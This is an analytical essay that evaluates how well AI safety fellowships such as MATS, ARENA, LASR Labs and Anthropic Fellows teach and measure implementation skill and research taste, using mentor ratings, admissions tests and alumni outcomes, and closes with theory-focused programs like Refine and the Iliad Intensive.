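In its later cohorts, MATS had mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. Taste is not on that list, though mentors may take some of it into account under research execution. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examined 370 sets of these ratings from four cohorts between 2024 and early 2026 using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the four ratings that varies most from one fellow to the next, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the four ratings were unrelated, each of these components would account for 25% of the variance. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation *r*, the first component would account for a share of

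(1 + 3*r*) / 4.

The first component accounted for 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% of the variance in the four cohorts, which corresponds to a typical correlation between ratings of about 0.47 to 0.59. Its weights were all between 0.44 and 0.53. Four equal weights would each be 0.5, so the component is nearly a plain average of the ratings. A fellow who scores high on domain skill will probably score high on mission alignment too.

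MATS attributed the correlations between ratings to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person influences each separate rating. The analysis can't establish this by itself, since people who are good at one part of research may really be good at the others. However, correlations are usually weaker among people who have already passed a selection (range restriction), so correlations of about a half are surprisingly high for a group chosen over most other applicants. There is also no obvious reason why people who care more about the mission should have better technical skills.

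Differences in how strictly mentors rate could produce the same pattern without any halo effect. If one mentor gives mostly 8s and another mostly 6s, all four ratings will rise and fall together across the cohort. MATS warned in 2023 that each mentor had their own standards. To separate these explanations, MATS could have two mentors rate the same fellow independently and compare one mentor's score for execution with the other's score for knowledge.

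The second component accounts for another 21–23% of the variance, so mentors do distinguish something. But with about 100 fellows per cohort, MATS advised against interpreting it. If a summer of mentoring improved only a fellow's code, the mentor would probably give higher scores across the board, and the scores might look the same if only the fellow's judgment had improved. Mentors' ratings therefore can't show which skill a fellowship improves, and without ratings from the start of the program they can't show improvement at all.

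The ratings also barely change from cohort to cohort. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 for the same four cohorts. During this period, MATS added a central review of applications to the streams' own reviews. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that regressions on information from the application forms accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three of these cohorts. It attributes much of the rest to the project and the match between fellow and mentor.

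### Research plans and predicted careers

The research plan is the closest thing MATS has to a graded test of problem selection. In winter 2023–24, former fellows marked each plan out of 100, with 20 points for the threat model (how AI might cause the harm), 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned work. The median grade was 76. If the plans showed who was good at choosing problems, and mentors valued that ability, the grades should correlate at least moderately with the mentors' ratings.

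Plan grades hardly agree with mentor ratings or later publication. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports rank correlations between plan grades and mentor ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three recent cohorts. The correlations between plan grades and later publication were about zero, from −0.04 to 0.08. With 70 to 100 fellows in a cohort, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.1, so only the 0.23 is even weak evidence of a relationship.

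One explanation is that the reviewers were looking for research that would reduce risk, while mentors were looking for people who got things done. Fellows may also not have tried very hard on the plans. In summer 2023, some neglected them because they already had funding or didn't want to stay for the extension, and some mentors told fellows to work on their research instead. A good choice of problem might also take several years to show results, so neither a mentor's rating nor an early paper would reflect it. MATS recommended keeping the plans as an exercise but not relying on them to measure how well fellows had done.

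Mentors' predictions about careers are easier to check. In winter 2023–24, they judged that 43 of 56 fellows (77%) could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. More than two years later, MATS's records listed at least one publication of any kind for 33 of 51 fellows from that cohort (65%). Mentors also thought that 23 of the 56 could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team. MATS followed up with 18 of the fellows who had stayed for the extension and found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier lab and done so by December 2024, although one person had taken a non-safety technical job at such a lab.

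The predictions look too optimistic, even allowing for fellows who changed their minds and for the small follow-up. Some of the error may have arisen because mentors judged fellows' work correctly but overestimated how many jobs there were.

### What alumni credit

In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programs completed a survey about their careers, a response rate of 46%. When MATS asked how it had helped them through hiring rounds, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could recognize.

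MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. When explaining how the program had helped, alumni most often mentioned increased research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and individual support from staff (13). MATS wrote in its commentary that connections and résumés dominate the list and that alumni name skill less often, but the counts support this only if categories are combined. Résumé, connections and references together have 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill, though one person may account for several. Alumni apparently value what they learned more than any other single benefit, but value access to jobs and people more overall.

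Neither survey distinguishes research taste from implementation skill, because both offered "research or technical skill" as a single answer. Alumni would have chosen it whether they had learned to run experiments faster or learned which experiments to skip.

The comments are more informative, although each comes from only one person. One respondent in 2024 said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly from a mentor but also from other experienced people. This sounds like Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by spending time in a community. Another respondent thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. A third would rather have attended MATS in 2024 than in 2023, because by then they had learned more machine learning at ARENA.

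The follow-up of the winter 2023–24 extension also suggests that fellowships are unreliable at teaching implementation skill. At least 60% of the 16 fellows who completed its first survey worried about being technically ready for the jobs they wanted, and MATS concluded that the program didn't seem to fully address this. Fellows had mostly learned technical skills through their projects, often by trial and error. Many were happy with that, but others would have liked structured materials, technical mentoring or pair programming, much like what ARENA offers. Those who asked for help with code mainly wanted it for research methods and particular machine learning techniques, not basic programming.

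Fellows learn from their peers as well as their mentors. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. ARENA also brings together able people who want to work on AI safety. If peers account for much of the effect of both kinds of program, we can learn less about the effects of exercises and mentors by comparing their graduates.

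### Jobs and papers at four programs

Two other programs publish figures on what happens to their participants. LASR Labs in London puts people into teams of three or four to write a paper with an experienced supervisor over 13 weeks. Participants spend an introductory week evaluating possible projects, because LASR Labs thinks it is essential to be able to tell which projects are promising, though this skill often takes many years to develop. In the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. The program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

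| Program | Jobs | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security | More than 215 in four years |
| ARENA 8.0 | 6 of 26 had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months | – |
| LASR Labs | 90% of past alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the spring 2025 papers |
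| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety | Over 65% of fellows published work from the fellowship |

ARENA's result looks much worse than the others, but ARENA counted jobs on the last day of a five-week course, while some MATS alumni have had more than four years to find one. ARENA also can't take credit for the six jobs it counted, because the participants had all arranged them before the course began. Another six participants were still in hiring processes, two of which had come about through being at ARENA's office. Those two people, out of 26, were the only effect on hiring that ARENA could identify by then, and it expected to learn more over the following months.

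The other figures measure different things. LASR Labs counts anyone who went on to work in the field, while MATS counts people who work in it now. Anthropic's 35% covers a single employer and leaves out fellows who found safety jobs elsewhere. MATS's own figures also cover different groups. In spring 2026, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. The later figure of 75% also includes 2025 graduates, so the drop doesn't show that alumni are leaving the field.

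Publication counts are also hard to compare. LASR Labs reports a share of papers, Anthropic reports a share of people, and MATS reports a total, which it gave alongside a count of more than 630 researchers in an August 2026 announcement. What counts as a publication varies too. In the 2024 alumni survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, but the most common type was a post on the forum LessWrong.

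MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has more useful data because it tracks individual fellows. It separates those who did only the main phase from those who also did the extension. The table gives the share of each group with at least one publication by spring 2026.

| Cohort | Main phase only | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 54% of 26 | 76% of 25 |
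| Summer 2024 | 62% of 42 | 94% of 33 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 70% of 27 | 80% of 46 |
| Summer 2025 | 48% of 21 | 63% of 75 |
| Early 2026 | 14% of 87 | – |

Fellows who did the extension published more often than those who didn't in all four cohorts that had both groups. Many extension fellows in 2024 said they had only started to build momentum in the main phase, so the extra months probably helped. But MATS had chosen them partly on their mentors' recommendations and partly on whether they had won outside funding, so they were likely to publish more anyway. The figure for the latest cohort is only 14% mostly because those fellows had little time to write anything up.

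The same may be true of Anthropic's program. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, more than 80% of the first cohort produced research papers, compared with over 65% currently for all cohorts. Anthropic planned the first cohort for only 10 to 15 people, and its members have had the longest to finish their papers.

A paper doesn't show which skill a fellow learned. The mentor may have supplied the research question and a teammate may have written the code, and fellows at Anthropic also have about $15,000 a month to spend on computing. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the program, but only 8% said MATS had made it much better. Fellowships probably lead to more papers, at least in part by giving people time, money and a question to work on.

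### Selection and double counting

Many fellows would have done alignment research anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter without the program, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and another 13% said the same with a mentor. MATS had accepted 15% of the 429 applicants. LASR Labs recruits people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year, so we would expect many of them to end up on one. Anthropic may be using its fellowship partly to evaluate candidates for permanent jobs, since it has said that strong performance can indicate a good fit. It reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in its previous cohorts received a full-time offer.

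Application forms alone predict publication fairly well. MATS fitted a model to predict who would publish from application data such as education, experience and coding test scores, and measured its accuracy by the AUC. This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen fellow who later published above a randomly chosen one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts. Those figures are probably too high, because MATS tested the model on the same fellows it was fitted to. There were also so few fellows that the true value for the summer 2024 cohort could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.88. In the two most recent cohorts, fellows who had published before MATS tended to publish after it, and the strongest predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's existing publication record.

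As with TARA's follow-up, alumni with good news are more likely to answer MATS's surveys, so MATS treats the 2025 results as an upper bound on its impact. The employment figures from that survey also look unreliable. For one group of 18 respondents, MATS lists 94% at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs, but it is unlikely that both figures describe current employers. In its commentary, MATS puts the share at safety organizations at 50–80% or more across cohorts.

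People also move between programs in both directions. Eight of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, including independent research, so some of them already had research experience. Others go from ARENA to MATS, and both programs can then count the same job. TARA's follow-up counts fellowships as successes, so a graduate who gets into MATS can raise TARA's success rate when they enter MATS and MATS's when they leave. Adding up the programs' figures would therefore exaggerate their combined effect. Giving all the credit to the last program someone attended would also be wrong, since the ARENA exercises may have made them useful to a mentor.

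### Comparing people who just missed a place

Randomly assigning places would be best, but the programs could also learn a good deal from applicants they have already turned down. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an offer should have been similar when they applied. MATS could look up both groups in public records after one, two and three years rather than rely on a survey. It would have to include everyone who received an offer, whether or not they accepted, and count the same kinds of publications and jobs for both groups.

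A single cohort would be too small for this. Suppose that MATS compared 60 people on each side of the line and that about half of them had published. The uncertainty in the difference between the two groups would be

√(0.25/60 + 0.25/60) ≈ 0.09,

or nine percentage points. The groups would have to differ by about 18 points before anyone could be confident that the difference wasn't chance, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts. Some people on the waiting list would also find a place at LASR Labs, Anthropic or ARENA, and the comparison would then measure the value of MATS over the next best program, not over nothing.

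Comparing exercises with mentoring would require following four groups with similar records at the start: people who did only ARENA, only MATS, both, or neither. Neel Nanda's stream came close to a small version of this in winter 2023–24. It gave 30 people the same several weeks of online training, which ended with a research sprint in pairs, and then admitted 10 of them to the mentored phase. But Nanda chose those 10 mainly on how well they had done in the sprint, so only the pairs near the borderline would be comparable, and there can't have been many.

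Even a perfect comparison of jobs and papers could not separate the four skills. Programs would also have to collect samples of participants' work on four tasks before and after the fellowship: building an experiment from a specification, following up ambiguous results, choosing between projects, and assessing an argument that contains a flawed definition. A different grader would score each task blind, so that a grader impressed by someone's code could not also raise their score for choosing a project.

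## What coding tests and research-taste tests predict

MATS already tests applicants on two of the four skills, using a timed coding test for implementation and an exercise in judging hypothetical research for research taste. If these skills are separate abilities rather than one, the tests should favor different people and predict different parts of a fellow's later work.

Results from both tests appear in 31 analyses of admissions data that MATS generated on May 10, 2026. The analyses are unsigned and are on a different website from MATS's own. An AI agent probably did much of the computing and writing, since the method notes in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refer to "project memory" and to CLAUDE.md, an instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent. People were also involved. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* credits some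 of the data work to "Sanyu", presumably the program manager described in MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, who runs the application process.

The analyses contain some mistakes. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that a software bug had silently emptied the columns for coding scores and mentors' rankings, and that it was fixed before the analyses began. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives sample sizes of 37 and 58 for two cohorts, while the detailed write-up gives 57 and 67. The numbers seem good enough to use, but MATS's interpretations of them need checking.

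### The coding test

Applicants to three cohorts took the same test, CodeSignal's commercial test of general programming. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admissions decisions and, for those admitted, with the average of the four ratings their mentors gave them.

| Cohort | Applicants tested | Accepted | AUC for acceptance | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with ratings |
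|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Early 2026 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Accepted applicants usually had higher coding test scores than rejected ones. This is partly circular, because reviewers probably looked at the scores. MATS also gave anyone caught cheating a zero, which would raise the AUC if it rejected those people. Among the fellows, however, those with higher scores didn't get better ratings. MATS called this a paradox and recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

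Weighted by the number of fellows, the three correlations average about −0.09. The uncertainty is

1 / √(54 + 67 + 68) ≈ 0.07,

where each cohort contributes its number of fellows minus three. The true correlation among fellows is therefore probably between −0.23 and +0.06, so small samples alone can't be hiding a strong positive one.

In a discussion titled *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a commenter on MATS's side said that coding scores and mentor ratings had both consistently increased. Those trends wouldn't show that coding skill leads to better ratings. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, so later fellows were presumably stronger in many ways.

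### Range restriction

MATS has mentor ratings only for the people it admitted, whose coding scores were higher and more alike than those of applicants in general. This narrower range can make coding scores look less predictive than they are. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical study of age and athletic performance that includes only college students. Age would seem to matter little, even though toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than healthy 20-year-olds.

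Selecting students by test score can greatly weaken the correlation between their scores and later performance. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, criticized a study that had found little value in the GRE, a standardized test for graduate school admission. The paper cites a psychology program that didn't use GRE scores in admissions, where the scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with later performance in research methods and related subjects. The correlations were much lower in programs that had selected students by GRE score.

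In the simplest case, where a program selects on the test score alone, the correlation among those admitted is

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²),

where *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants. If the true correlation is 0.40 and selection halves the spread, then

*r*′ = 0.20 / √0.88 ≈ 0.21.

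A test with predictive value could therefore look rather weak. But 0.21 is still higher than MATS's average of −0.09 by about four times the uncertainty. Selection would have to cut the spread to about a seventh of its original size to reduce a correlation of 0.40 to 0.06, the top of the plausible range.

Admission probably reduced the spread of scores by much less than half. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 suggest a reduction of only 5–15%, because many people with mediocre scores got in. A correlation of 0.40 would then still be about 0.35 or higher among fellows. Range restriction of this kind also never turns a positive correlation negative, so it can't explain the null result by itself.

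### Weak coders with other strengths

MATS doesn't select on the coding score alone, which introduces a different bias, because an applicant with a poor score usually needs some other strength to get in, such as good publications. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow in the autumn 2026 cohort reports scoring 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range. The fellow still got a place with OpenAI's safety team, and thought an essay about research ideas was the main reason for the interview.

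If most of the weak coders among the fellows have other strengths like this, mentors may rate them as highly as the strong coders. Weissman calculated how far selection can distort the relationship between two strengths, an effect statisticians call collider bias. Suppose the strengths are unrelated among applicants, follow bell curves and count equally, and a program admits everyone whose total is above average. Among those admitted, the strengths will have a correlation of −0.47. The same reasoning gives about −0.7 if the program takes only the top tenth.

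Small simulated the consequences for later performance. Each simulated student had two traits that improved performance, and the program admitted the top 23%. Among the admitted students, a trait could have a weak or even negative correlation with performance, especially if the program had weighted it wrongly in admissions.

A rough calculation shows how much of MATS's result this could explain. Suppose that reviewers form an overall verdict on each applicant and admit the top tenth. Let *a* be the verdict's correlation with coding scores and *b* its correlation with later performance, both among all applicants. For bell curves, the correlation between coding and performance among fellows is

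*r*′ = (*r* − 0.83*ab*) / √((1 − 0.83*a*²)(1 − 0.83*b*²)),

where 0.83 reflects how selective the program is. A value of 0.5 for *a* fits the AUCs in the table, and 0.5 for *b* is a guess. With these values, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.24, and one of 0.20 would disappear altogether. MATS's −0.09 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.14, or 0.23 if reviewers were better judges and *b* were 0.7. Coding scores may well have a weak relationship with performance that selection has hidden, but it would be difficult to hide a strong one.

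The separate ratings also suggest that MATS accepted weaker coders for other strengths. Coding scores correlated with mentors' ratings of mission alignment at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. These correlations are all negative and average about −0.25, although MATS described the correlations for individual ratings as small and inconsistent. Weak coders may have got in because they cared more about AI safety, or strong programmers in the applicant pool may have cared less about it.

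Research execution is the rating closest to implementation skill, and its correlations were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04. The halo effect may have blurred these ratings, so a measure of engineering that doesn't depend on a mentor's impression would help.

### A second engineering test

For the summer 2026 cohort, Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants to their shared stream a five-hour research engineering task designed independently of MATS's scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.15 between the coding test and this task among the 87 people who completed it, with a plausible range from −0.08 to 0.36. These applicants had all passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation would probably be higher in a broader group. That year's coding test was a custom version, so the result may not apply to the earlier test.

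Both tests were supposed to measure something like implementation skill, but a general programmer can write correct code quickly without knowing how to diagnose a failed training run, a skill that ARENA's exercises let people practice. The null result for CodeSignal is therefore stronger evidence against using that test than against the importance of implementation skill in a fellowship.

MATS also tried advancing strong coders when the rest of their application fell short. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 14 such people from the top tenth of coding scores in summer 2026. Streams rank the applicants they want, and 5 of the 14 (36%) were ranked by at least one stream, compared with none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced normally. MATS concluded that the exception had clearly been worthwhile, but the comparison group was much weaker overall, averaging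 0.06 on the 0-to-4 application score while the strong coders averaged 2.55. A fairer comparison is with all applicants at that stage, of whom streams ranked 19%. With only 14 strong coders, the difference between 36% and 19% could easily be chance.

### Judging hypothetical research

The summer 2026 analysis was the first to include the taste test. Streams on the empirical track could ask applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. In the following round, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, applicants spent about an hour and a half proposing hypotheses and prioritizing follow-ups for a fictional AI scenario. The task resembles the choice a team faces after its probe reaches 95% accuracy, but applicants don't run the experiments they choose.

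MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the nanobot test. The test's AUC for predicting whether at least one stream ranked a person was 0.63, with a plausible range from 0.57 to 0.69. The relationship was more noticeable at the extremes.

| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
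| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored as well as the top group, which suggests that a language model could already write a very good answer. A high score from an unsupervised applicant is therefore weak evidence of their research taste, unless MATS can reliably detect AI use. These applicants don't explain the overall result, because the other four groups alone give an AUC of about 0.63.

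The people who took the test had stronger applications than those who didn't, and streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the others. MATS warned that this makes the AUC look too high. That seems doubtful, because the AUC only compares test takers with each other, and a narrower range of ability would more often lower it. But the result may not hold for applicants to streams that didn't ask for the test.

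A more serious problem is that the outcome measured was whether applicants were selected, not how good their research was. The streams had asked for the test and presumably saw the results, so a high score could have helped an applicant even if it had nothing to do with taste. The CodeSignal test predicted selection better than this test did, but it did not predict mentors' ratings.

Mentor ratings from the summer cohort would be much more informative. None existed in May, and MATS doesn't seem to have published any since the program ended in August. It has still made testing a standard part of admissions. For the winter 2027 cohort, empirical applicants who pass the first stage must complete one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical implementation before they choose streams. The coding assessment takes three to five hours, so MATS has kept its coding test but changed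 it.

### Taste and the rest of the application

MATS also compared the taste test with the composite, the overall application score for summer 2026, which combined the language models' grades as

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS multiplied the research score by a factor of at most 1, depending on how relevant the applicant's experience was. Technical execution covered machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics.

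The composite predicted rankings about as well as the taste test did, with an AUC of 0.62 among the same people. But the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03. If both had mainly measured general ability, the same applicants should have done well on both.

Random scoring can't fully explain the near-zero correlation. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the two parts of the taste test, so people who did well on one part tended to do well on the other. This consistency could reflect taste, or it could reflect clear writing, careful reading or undetected help from AI.

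Range restriction is a better explanation, since MATS had used the composite to decide who reached the stage where streams gave the test. The restriction shows in the composite's AUC for predicting rankings, which was 0.82 among all empirical applicants but only 0.68 among those who reached that stage. However, with 393 people, the correlation with taste is uncertain by only about 0.05. Even if selection had halved the spread of composite scores, a correlation above about 0.25 among all applicants would be unlikely.

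The taste test thus seems to measure something the composite mostly misses, but it may not be the taste that researchers get from experience. Research skills made up half of the composite, and if researchers learn taste on the job, those with more experience should have better taste. The language models may have graded that experience badly, or some applicants may have written papers without choosing the question. A short exercise about nanobots also may not require much of what they had learned.

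Adding the taste score to the composite should help predict which applicants streams want. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the score from the first part of the taste test raised the AUC by 0.05, although the plausible range just included zero. Adding the coding score raised it by 0.01.

Streams also differ in what they look for. In MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses*, the median correlation between the composite and a stream's own ranking was about 0.20, and for some streams it was negative. Interpretability streams put more weight on mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams put more on software engineering and soft skills. When MATS fitted weights to the rankings in *Are the composite weights right?*, research skills received 57% of the weight and machine learning engineering received none. Mentors may have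 seen no need for more engineering skill in applicants who had already passed a technical screen, or the software and mathematics grades may have measured the same skills.

### Predicting ratings from an application

MATS modeled mentors' ratings in the three CodeSignal cohorts using the coding score and other parts of the application, namely education and counts of skills at different levels of experience. For the last two cohorts, the models also used reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The models explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings (*R*²) in the three cohorts, respectively.

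As with its publication model, MATS tested these on the fellows they were fitted to, only 55 to 67 per cohort, and the size of the resulting error can be estimated. A model with *k* predictors that have no connection with the ratings will still have an average *R*² of

*k* / (*n* − 1)

for *n* fellows. MATS seems to have used five predictors for the first cohort, which would give about 0.09 by chance, slightly more than the 0.08 it found. With nine predictors for the others, the usual correction reduces 0.34 to about 0.23 and 0.26 to about 0.12. MATS's summary says that applications explain less than 25% of the variation, which contradicts its own figure of 0.34 but is about right after this correction.

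The four human reviewers' application scores were better predictors than a language model's count of skills at three levels, with an *R*² of 0.16 and 0.18 in two cohorts, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 for the counts. MATS noted that this wasn't a fair test of its newer system, which also turns the counts into more detailed scores.

No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, and MATS recommended using applications mainly to identify people who are unlikely to succeed. But mentors judge fellows by different standards, so even a perfect measure of research skill would appear to predict fellows' success poorly.

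A few weeks of working with someone may reveal more than an application does. In summer 2026, 23 people whom Neel Nanda had trained also went through MATS's general process. Streams ranked 5 of the 9 who passed the composite stage and 8 of the 14 who failed it, so the composite did not predict which of them a mentor would want. Nanda runs a separate selection process and may have ranked many of them personally. Nanda had presumably seen them do research, which would be a good reason to overrule a score based on their applications, but mentors may also just prefer people they know.

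### Separate skills or narrow tests

Test results would show that implementation skill and taste are separate if two tests of the same skill agreed much better than tests of different skills. MATS's data don't show this. The two engineering tests correlated at 0.15 and the taste test and the composite at 0.03, but given the uncertainty, the two correlations could easily be the same. The composite also isn't a pure measure of implementation. The correlation between the taste test and the coding test would be a more direct comparison, but MATS doesn't seem to have published it.

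The results fit the view that coding and research taste are separate skills, and they are hard to reconcile with a single general research ability that every test measures well. They could also mean that each test only measures how good people are at that kind of test. MATS could distinguish these explanations by giving the same applicants two coding tasks and two taste scenarios, with different people grading each one.

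Even clear evidence that coding and taste are separate skills wouldn't show whether taste can be taught. Reading and arithmetic are separate skills, and schools teach both. MATS tests applicants before they start, so their scores reflect any natural talent as well as what they had already learned, from whatever source. The taste test could still be one of the before-and-after tasks needed to compare ARENA and MATS, if participants took it under supervision with a different scenario each time. If scores rose as much at ARENA as at MATS, it would be harder to argue that people need a mentor to learn the part of taste that the test measures.

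## Attempts to teach theoretical and conceptual alignment research

In MATS's taste test, applicants say which experiment they would run next. Theorists often have no experiment to run, because they work on definitions, proofs and arguments about AI systems that may not exist yet. Their work depends heavily on conceptual judgment, and a theorist who frames a problem badly may not find out for years. Since 2022, several small programs have tried to teach this kind of research in very different ways. Most of the evidence comes from organizers' accounts of cohorts of 5 to 30 people, so it can't show how well any method works on average. But the organizers often describe where participants got stuck, which helps show what a curriculum can teach.

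### Five people and no new agendas

Refine had the most ambitious goal, which was to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. The London AI safety company Conjecture ran it from August to October 2022. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that no existing approach looked sufficient, so the field needed people to work on the problem from many more angles. It described programs like MATS as unlikely to supply them, because newcomers who learn the field from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's view of the problem. Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, therefore mentored participants as a generalist, criticizing any approach without training them in one.

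Two of the five participants already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers can know anything about future systems. For the next ten weeks, each participant came up with ideas and discussed each idea's assumptions and limits with Shimi. If an idea seemed worth extending, the participant kept working on it. Otherwise, they wrote it up and started on another.

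In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judges that none of the five reached the target. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

Shimi also reported that all five participants had gained a deep model of the alignment problem, and several alignment researchers gave similar feedback. But some participants had worked on alignment before, so they may already have had part of that model. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Five established researchers had agreed in advance to assess at least some of the final work, but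 Conjecture published only the gist of researchers' comments, some of which were negative.

Shimi blamed recruitment, selection and the program itself. Conjecture had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, which were unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. Conjecture looked for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes, cope with independent research and start on conceptual alignment immediately, but every participant needed to improve in at least one of these areas. During the program, the group mostly discussed two of Shimi's favorite frameworks and gave feedback on ideas. In hindsight, Shimi wished the program had included more explicit exercises, an early effort to find holes in models of alignment, and a quick tour of existing research.

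The recommendation to use exercises is surprising from a program designed to produce original thinkers. Shimi didn't expect exercises to produce new agendas by themselves, but thought they would have given participants a good model of the problem sooner. The mentor could then have spent less time turning half-formed ideas into something relevant to alignment.

Others have since judged Refine less harshly. One commenter argued that even a perfect program would rarely produce a new direction and that most successes would be variations on existing approaches, but agreed that three months was clearly too short. Another suggested asking established researchers whether participants seemed well on their way to something promising.

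The numbers support these replies. If each participant had a one-in-five chance of founding a new agenda, which would be an extraordinary success rate, all five would still fail with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Refine's result is therefore weak evidence that originating agendas can't be taught, though it gives no reason to think that three months of feedback is enough. Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of producing new researchers, because it leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. Conjecture planned no second cohort. Two of the five participants later helped to teach other people. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-wrote the announcement of a new set of course materials, and Linda Linsefors mentored at a seminar.

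### What a solution sheet can check

The Iliad Intensive is a month-long course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) contains lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions from the first round, released partly so that others could study on their own. About 20 people contributed to the materials.

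The Intensive resembles ARENA with more mathematics and less coding. Students work from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, and usually start a new module each day. Iliad, which runs the program, had 40 applicants for the April 2026 round and a cohort of 16. One module covers singular learning theory, which explains how neural networks learn when many settings of their weights do the same thing. In the module on debate, students prove that a judge with limited computing power can use a debate between ideal opponents to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The module also covers why debaters with finite abilities may not achieve this.

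The module on agent foundations includes Löb's theorem, a result in logic that is a good example of what an exercise can check. Suppose that an AI system acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms *T* that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Let *P* be the statement that a certain action is safe, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". To trust the successor without redoing its work, the first system would like to prove □*P* → *P*, meaning that if the successor finds a proof of safety, the action really is safe. Löb's theorem states that

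if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

The first system can therefore show that the successor's proof would be reliable only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to check every action in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of having a successor.

An exercise can take students through the proof in four steps:

1. Construct a sentence ψ that *T* proves equivalent to □ψ → *P*. A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.
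2. Show that □ψ → □*P*. If *T* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and together these give a proof of *P*.
3. Combine this with the assumption □*P* → *P* to get □ψ → *P*. This is equivalent to ψ, so *T* has now proved ψ.
4. Since *T* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and *P* follows from step 3.

A teaching assistant can find the exact line where a student's proof goes wrong. A student might assume that whatever the theory *T* proves is true, which *T* can't generally prove about itself. Someone studying at home could find the same mistake by comparing their proof with a solution.

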